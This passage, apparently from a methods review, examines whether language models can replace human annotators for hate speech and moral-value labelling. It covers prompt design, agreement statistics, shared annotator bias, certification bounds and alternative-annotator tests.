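The first version of the TikTok study, from April 2026, reported worse results for GPT-5.2. Its prompt asked for a single label, and GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2% of the pool anti-immigrant. Classifiers trained on those labels flagged too many comments. When the researchers switched to the two questions that the crowd workers had answered, the share fell to 21.8%, and GPT-5.2's agreement with the crowd majority on the test comments rose from 77.3% to 84.4%. Classifiers trained on the new labels made about 2.1 false positives for every false negative, the same as those trained on human labels. The ratio was 3.2 for classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, which was also given the two questions.

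Human annotators had also needed two questions instead of one. In a pilot, ten workers judged only whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.175. The later group, which answered two questions, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49.

Hakimi and colleagues attribute the model's improvement to splitting the question, but the definition also changed. The single-label prompt counted opposition to "immigration policies" as anti-immigrant, which could include much ordinary policy criticism. The later prompt asked whether the comment portrayed immigrants themselves negatively. An experiment that split the question without changing the definition would show how much each change contributed.

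GPT-5.2 still flagged comments about border control at a rate 49 percentage points higher than people did, and Qwen3.5 at a rate 55 points higher. Hakimi and colleagues suggest that the models react to border vocabulary whatever the writer's stance. The models may also have followed the guidelines more literally than the workers did, because the German text lists demands for stricter borders among the ways of portraying immigrants negatively.

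Nakamura and colleagues tested the effect of a clearer codebook. The task was to decide whether advice to American presidents during Cold War crises discussed an adversary's domestic politics. They added sharper definitions, rules on what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases, then relabelled the same texts. Alpha among the three people rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the people, but two small older models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions.

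The human improvement may be exaggerated, since the three annotators had written the new rules and had seen the texts before. The models had neither advantage, so their improvement is better evidence that the clearer rules helped. Their improvement also means that a model can score poorly because the codebook is poor. A developer who replaced the model with people but kept the same instructions might get labels that were no more consistent.

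### Why models agree with one another

Language models often agree with each other more than people do. In the election study by Wang and colleagues, six models labelled posts for hate speech using the same definitions as the crowd workers. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.62 between pairs of models and 0.32 between pairs of workers. But kappa between each model and the workers' majority label was only 0.28 to 0.46.

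High agreement among models is weaker evidence of accuracy if they tend to make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right on 80% of posts can agree on 60% to 100% of them, depending on how often they are wrong about the same posts. Shared mistakes are plausible because developers train their models on overlapping text from the web, often with similar methods. The six models in Wang and colleagues' study also included two from each of three companies. The researchers acknowledge that overlapping or biased training data complicates the comparison with people.

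The lower agreement with the crowd doesn't prove that the models shared an error, though. Three inconsistent workers produce an unreliable majority label, so even a perfect model would disagree with it fairly often. Deciding between these explanations requires labels from another annotator with trustworthy judgment.

A related problem appears when one company's model grades another of its models. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) tested hate speech detectors on text written by language models. On a set with human labels, OpenAI's moderation service had the second-highest F1, behind TweetHate, an open classifier. On a newly generated set labelled by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the OpenAI service did best on every measure. The researchers think this is probably because OpenAI developed both models. But the two sets also contained different texts, so the comparison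 can't confirm that explanation.

Nakamura and colleagues recommend running several models and sending the texts on which they disagree to human reviewers. This should find many ambiguous texts at little cost. It will miss any text on which all the models make the same mistake, so reviewers also need to see a random sample of the texts on which the models agree.

### Hate speech in Bangla

Most of these comparisons used English or German, languages with plentiful training text. Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla social media comments, using the majority vote of three graduate students as the reference labels. The models often had F1 scores below 45%, and the researchers concluded that none was a "human-like" annotator.

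The prompts gave each model an identity, such as "female" or "journalist", and the researchers counted any change in label between identities as bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 31% of its labels between "journalist" and "not journalist". Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model than many of the others, changed fewer than 1% between "female" and "not female". People with different identities sometimes do label differently, so a model asked to play a role may be following the instruction. But developers who want stable labels still need to know that changing a word or two in the prompt can change many of them.

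The models' explanations also closely resembled the students', even when the models chose the wrong label. Hasan and colleagues compared the explanations using automatic measures of similarity, which they acknowledge tend to give high scores to almost everything.

Language is only one possible cause of the low scores. Annotators had to choose among six labels, five of them for overlapping kinds of harmful speech. One comment demanded that a man be beaten with shoes and thrown out of an organisation. The reference label was "violence", but "harmful" and "offensive" were also available, and a model that chose either would have been marked wrong. Scores rose when the researchers reduced the number of labels, most of all when they removed "offensive". Nobody tested the models on matching English comments with the same six labels, so it is unknown how much the language itself contributed to the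 low scores.

The standard for a human-like annotator was also demanding. A model needed an F1 and a kappa of at least 85% against the reference labels, plus high scores for its reasons and its stability. In the TikTok study, an expert and the crowd majority had a kappa of 0.73, so competent people might have failed this test. The models were mostly from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5. Current ones may do considerably better, but developers can't assume so, because good results in English don't measure how well a model understands Bangla insults.

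### Who settles a disagreement

When a model and a person label a text differently, whether the model made an error depends on whose label is treated as correct. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to relabel the 7,838 human-labelled texts in the original HateBench dataset. Its labels matched 86.4% of the human labels. Among the mismatches, it changed 748 texts from non-hate to hate and 270 from hate to non-hate.

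GPT-5-mini flagged too much when measured against the human labels, with a recall of 0.92 and a precision of 0.82. Becker and colleagues did not have the mismatches reviewed, so some of the 748 texts may be hate speech that the original annotators overlooked. GPT-5-mini's label differed from the human one for about 29% of texts written by OPT, an older model with less coherent output, compared with 6% of those from GPT-3.5. F1 was 0.75 for texts about Asian people, 0.76 for texts about Black people and 0.96 for texts about Christians. Some of that gap may reflect how common hate speech was in the texts about each group, but a researcher who used these labels to compare how detectors treat different groups could mistake GPT-5-mini's errors for the detectors'.

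In the TikTok study, an outside expert relabelled 120 test comments without seeing the crowd workers' labels, and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 comments where the workers had been unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where they had split, so a unanimous vote predicted the expert's label much better than a divided one.

The expert agreed with Qwen3.5 on only 75.8% of the same comments. In 26 of the 29 disagreements, Qwen3.5 called a comment anti-immigrant and the expert did not. Since the expert flagged 36 of the 120 comments, Qwen3.5 must have flagged 59. The crowd flagged 38. According to the expert's notes, some comments were too short or vague to link to immigrants, and others took a restrictive position on policy without clearly demeaning anyone. GPT-5.2, whose labels trained the better classifiers, agreed with the crowd more often than Qwen3.5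 did. It might also have agreed more often with the expert, but the researchers reported that comparison only for Qwen3.5.

The expert on moral values in Skorski and Landowska's study mostly sided with the model, but saw only posts where a model had found more than the annotators did. The TikTok sample is fairer because the researchers didn't choose it for such disagreements, but it still relies on one person's reading of the guidelines. That person did not treat a restrictive position as hostile in itself, although the guidelines list demands for stricter borders as a sign of hostility. Some of Qwen3.5's extra flags may have been correct if the rule is read literally.

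## What it means for a model to score higher than its annotators

In the studies of moral values in text, language models often matched the other annotators' combined answers better than individual annotators did. A model can even score higher than every annotator in a group on this measure, for simple arithmetic reasons.

Suppose that six annotators answer a yes-or-no question about many texts, and that each is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. In a leave-one-out comparison, the majority of five annotators is the reference for the sixth. The chance that at least three of the five are right is

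0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.942

The sixth annotator matches this reference when both are right or both are wrong:

0.80 × 0.942 + 0.20 × 0.058 = 0.765

So each of the six annotators scores 76.5%. A model that is always right scores 94.2%, losing points only on the texts where the majority is wrong. A model that is right 85% of the time scores 81%, which is still higher than any of the annotators. Each annotator's mistakes count in full against that annotator, while the mistakes of the other five mostly cancel out in the vote.

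### Bounds on an accuracy that nobody can observe

In practice nobody knows how often annotators are right, because the only labels available are their own. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that agreement figures can still be enough to conclude that a model is more accurate than the average annotator. The paper assumes that every item has an unobserved true label, and derives an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. The conclusion follows if the model's lower bound is above the annotators' upper bound.

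For *K* annotators, the upper bound is

average accuracy ≤ √( (1/*K*²) ∑*ᵢ* ∑*ⱼ* Pr(ℓ*ᵢ* = ℓ*ⱼ*) )

where Pr(ℓ*ᵢ* = ℓ*ⱼ*) is the share of texts on which annotators *i* and *j* give the same label. The sum includes each annotator paired with themselves, which counts as 1. The reasoning is that two annotators who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. Xu and colleagues also assume that when one annotator is right, another is at least as likely to be right as usual.

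In the example, two annotators agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of texts. With five annotators there are 25 pairs, five of them self-pairs, so the bound is

√( (5 × 1 + 20 × 0.68) / 25 ) = √0.744 = 0.863

The annotators' real accuracy of 0.80 is below this bound, which holds even without the assumption. If a share *q* of the annotators are right about a text, at least *q*² of the pairs agree on it, and the average of *q*² is never less than the square of the average *q*.

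The lower bound is the model's agreement with the combined label:

Pr(ℓ_model = ℓ_combined) ≤ Pr(ℓ_model = ℓ_true)

The method assumes that when the combined label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the true label than any particular wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, that means the model is right on more than half of the texts that the majority gets wrong. The model then loses more credit for being right when the majority is wrong than it gains from sharing the majority's mistakes. The perfect model's 94.2% is above 86.3%, so the method correctly certifies it as better than the average annotator.

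Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on generated pictures of 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten crowd workers named the most common colour or shape, and the correct answer was computed. Both assumptions held, but the models in this test had learned to detect objects in generated pictures, so they were unlikely to make the same counting mistakes as people. A language model trained on people's writing is more likely to share their prejudices.

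They also applied the method to published results on two language tasks. On a sentiment test, the best model scored 0.971 against an upper bound of 0.960 for people. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the figures were 0.919 and 0.904. They put their confidence that the model beats the average annotator at 0.62 on the first task and 0.9999 on the second. These confidence scores account for the limited number of test items but not for the possibility that an assumption is false. The scores also rely on a lower version of the bound that leaves out self-pairs. The proof does not cover this version for small groups of annotators. With the proven bound, the same formula gives a confidence of about 0.71 on the second task and none on the first.

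### When annotators share a bias

Now suppose that annotators tend to misjudge one text in ten in the same way, perhaps because they mistake a harmless expression in an unfamiliar dialect for an insult. Each annotator is wrong about these texts 80% of the time and, as before, right about the others 80% of the time.

We can compare a model that is always right with one that always gives the answer annotators lean toward, and so is right on the ordinary texts and wrong on the rest.

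| | Ordinary texts (90%) | Texts with shared bias (10%) | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator is right | 80% | 20% | 74% |
| Two annotators agree | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| The majority of five is right | 94.2% | 5.8% | 85.4% |
| The copying model is right | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| The copying model matches the majority | 94.2% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| The perfect model matches the majority | 94.2% | 5.8% | 85.4% |

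The perfect model's score is 0.9 × 0.942 + 0.1 × 0.058 = 0.854. The upper bound for annotators is still 0.863, because they agree with one another as often as before. The method therefore certifies the copying model and not the perfect one. (Without self-pairs the upper bound would be √0.68 = 0.825 and both would pass, but the copying model would still have the higher score.)

The copying model violates the assumption behind the lower bound. The majority is wrong on 14.6% of texts, and the copying model is wrong on 64% of those, while the assumption requires less than half. So its score of 94.2% overstates its accuracy of 90%. It is still more accurate than the average annotator, who is right 74% of the time, so the certificate is correct here even though the ranking of the two models is not. But if the shared bias affected 60% of texts, the copying model would still score 94.2% while being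 right only 40% of the time, compared with 44% for the annotators.

Nobody could detect this bias from the labels alone. Five annotators who each have an 80% chance of mislabeling a harmless text as toxic produce the same pattern of votes as five who each have an 80% chance of recognizing a toxic one. Adding annotators doesn't help either, because with a hundred per text, the copying model would score nearly 100% and the perfect model about 90%.

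Asking an expert to settle only the disputes between model and majority, as Skorski and Landowska did, could be misleading. The copying model disagrees with the majority on 5.8% of texts and is right about nine in ten of these, so the expert would mostly side with the model. But nearly all of the model's mistakes are on texts where it agrees with the majority. An expert who checked a random sample of those texts would find that one label in ten is wrong.

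A model can also pass its errors to the people who produce the reference labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) compared labels that people made with and without a language model's help. For one of its 20 labels, on trust and relationships in community organisations, GPT-4's F1 was 0.28 against the majority vote of five unassisted people, but 0.82 against the majority vote of people it had assisted. The second score could be higher because GPT-4 drew people's attention to things they would have missed, or because they accepted its mistakes.

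### How the human score was measured

Even with sound reference labels, a model may look better than people because researchers measured human performance badly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem in tests of language understanding, including SuperGLUE, where the best systems outscored people on six of the ten tasks.

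On almost all of these tasks, systems answered the full test set while people answered only a sample, in one case 3% of it. The human scores were also not comparable with each other. Most came from a majority vote, but one was an average of individual scores. In the worked example, switching from a majority vote to an average would lower human accuracy from 94.2% to 80%. Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour and was unreported for one task.

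Some reference labels were also wrong. One question asked what causes changes in an object's motion, and the reference marked "Mass of the object" as correct but "The object's mass" as incorrect. A careful person would mark both answers the same way and so disagree with the reference on one of them. A system can sometimes match faulty labels like these by learning accidental patterns in how people built the dataset.

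Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that the evidence did not support claims of superhuman understanding, but that it did not show people were better either. The systems they discussed are long out of date, and ChatGPT, then new, still scored below people on several of the tasks. But most of their objections are about how researchers measure human performance, so they still apply to stronger models. Bulla and colleagues avoid one of these problems in their leave-one-out comparison by scoring people and models on the same texts.

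### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns the leave-one-out comparison into a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace annotators. The procedure needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 labelled items.

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate what share of the remaining annotators the model agrees with, and what share the left-out person agrees with.
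2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is higher than the person's rate minus an allowance, ε.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper a model is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.2 for experts. These figures are generous. If the six annotators in the worked example were experts, a model would need to match the majority more than 56.5% of the time (0.765 − 0.2 = 0.565). Given enough texts, a model that was right only 58% of the time would pass, even though the experts were right 80% of the time.

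The researchers also prove that, for tasks with fixed categories, the best possible model under their measure always predicts the majority vote. So if annotators share a bias, the model that copies them would beat the perfect model on this test too.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of six models from 2024 passed with some form of prompt. None of the datasets concerned toxicity or hate speech, but some were subjective. In one, experts judged the emotional support in replies to queer teenagers by answering ten questions about each reply. Two OpenAI models passed on this dataset overall. When the researchers tested the questions separately, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On another dataset, where the task was to choose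 the better of two chatbot conversations, no model passed with a plain prompt.

Calderon and colleagues note that in hate speech annotation, the one annotator who spots a problem often belongs to an underrepresented group and is outvoted. They suggest giving such annotators, or the labels they choose, more weight. Researchers who do so have to decide whose answers matter most before they run the test.

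### Newer models on hate speech, abuse and safety

An overlapping team, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), tested newer models on such tasks in *AltRA-Test*. They repeatedly draw three people's labels for each item and replace one with the model's. The model passes if this raises disagreement, measured as 1 minus Krippendorff's alpha, by no more than a tenth, with a margin for sampling error. Because the test doesn't depend on who gave each label, it also works for crowdsourced data in which everyone labelled different items.

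| Dataset | What people judged | Alpha among people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | Severity of hate speech | 0.53 | No model passed with the default prompt |
| ConvAbuse | Abuse in conversations with chatbots | 0.72 | With Gemini 3.1 Pro, alpha was 0.73; with the small Gemma 3 4B, 0.41 |
| Scruples | Who is at fault in everyday conflicts | 0.38 | With Gemini 3.1 Pro, alpha was 0.45; with Llama 3.2 3B, 0.08 |
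| DICES | Safety of chatbot replies | 0.20 | 4 of 11 models passed with their best prompt |

Passing the test means less when annotators agree less. A model can still pass if alpha falls from 0.72 to about 0.69 on ConvAbuse, or from 0.20 to 0.12 on DICES, a loss of 40%. Omar and colleagues designed the margin this way because some disagreement is normal in subjective tasks, and they recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In their simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when alpha was above 0.1.

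The researchers then repeated the DICES test within 13 groups of annotators defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three models failed among Latinx annotators, and one of them also failed in two other groups. All the failures were narrow, and with 13 tests per model, some could be due to chance. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models serve Latinx users worse.

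The evidence that the test works is better when the right answer is known. On pictures of animals and vehicles with established labels, the test passed 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. When the researchers simulated shared mistakes, the test still rarely passed a model that was worse than the annotators. But the simulated annotators favoured the same wrong label only when they made a mistake, so the majority was usually right. That is much milder than a bias that makes most annotators wrong about the same texts. The researchers acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that models share with people.

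### What the true label could be

The true label is easy to define when people are counting coloured shapes, but much harder to define for toxicity. Chew and colleagues point out that in survey research the true value belongs to the person answering. Someone who watches three hours of television a day might report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Machine learning researchers usually attach the true value to the text instead, which works only if everyone is trying to answer the same question.

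The upper bound on accuracy can be calculated even when a question has no single right answer. When Röttger and colleagues asked 20 people whether they personally felt that posts were hateful, pairs agreed 73.9% of the time on average. The formula then gives an upper bound of about 0.87, which would mean that the average person was wrong about at least 13% of the posts, but people can hardly be wrong that often about their own feelings.

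Researchers could define the true label as the average opinion, the answer that most people in some population would give. Under this definition, the shared bias in the example is no longer an error, so the copying model becomes perfect and the model that was always right is now wrong about one text in ten. A model that outscores annotators is then a better guide to public opinion than any one member of the public, which is useful for predicting how readers will react but isn't especially surprising. The definition also counts sincere minority views as inaccurate, even after disagreement deconvolution has removed people's slips. In simulations by Omar and colleagues with two groups of annotators who held different standards, a model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if the model made fewer mistakes than people did.

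A written rule provides a firmer standard. The true label is then the one the rule requires when applied correctly, so the majority can be wrong, for example because most annotators forgot an exception. A model that follows the rule more closely can be more accurate than all of them, and a reviewer can confirm this by pointing to the relevant sentence in the rule. This definition best suits Xu and colleagues' theory, and it is the natural one for a platform enforcing a policy. But a rule can be unfair or leave some cases undecided, and even an expert may not apply it literally, as the TikTok study showed.

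The third possibility is a considered expert judgment, the conclusion that a well-informed person would reach after studying the context and hearing objections. This suits identifying moral values in a text, because an expert can cite the words that appeal to loyalty or care. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of their test that compares how often a model and a non-expert match a single expert. They warn that researchers can make a model look good by choosing weak non-experts. Researchers also can't tell from one expert's labels how often that expert is wrong, so a second expert should label the same texts independently. It is less clear who would count as an expert on whether a joke demeans a group or whether an act is wrong.

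A high score under one definition does not imply a high score under another. For example, a model that matches Skorski and Landowska's weighted consensus, which is closest to the average opinion, has not necessarily identified the moral appeals in a text correctly.
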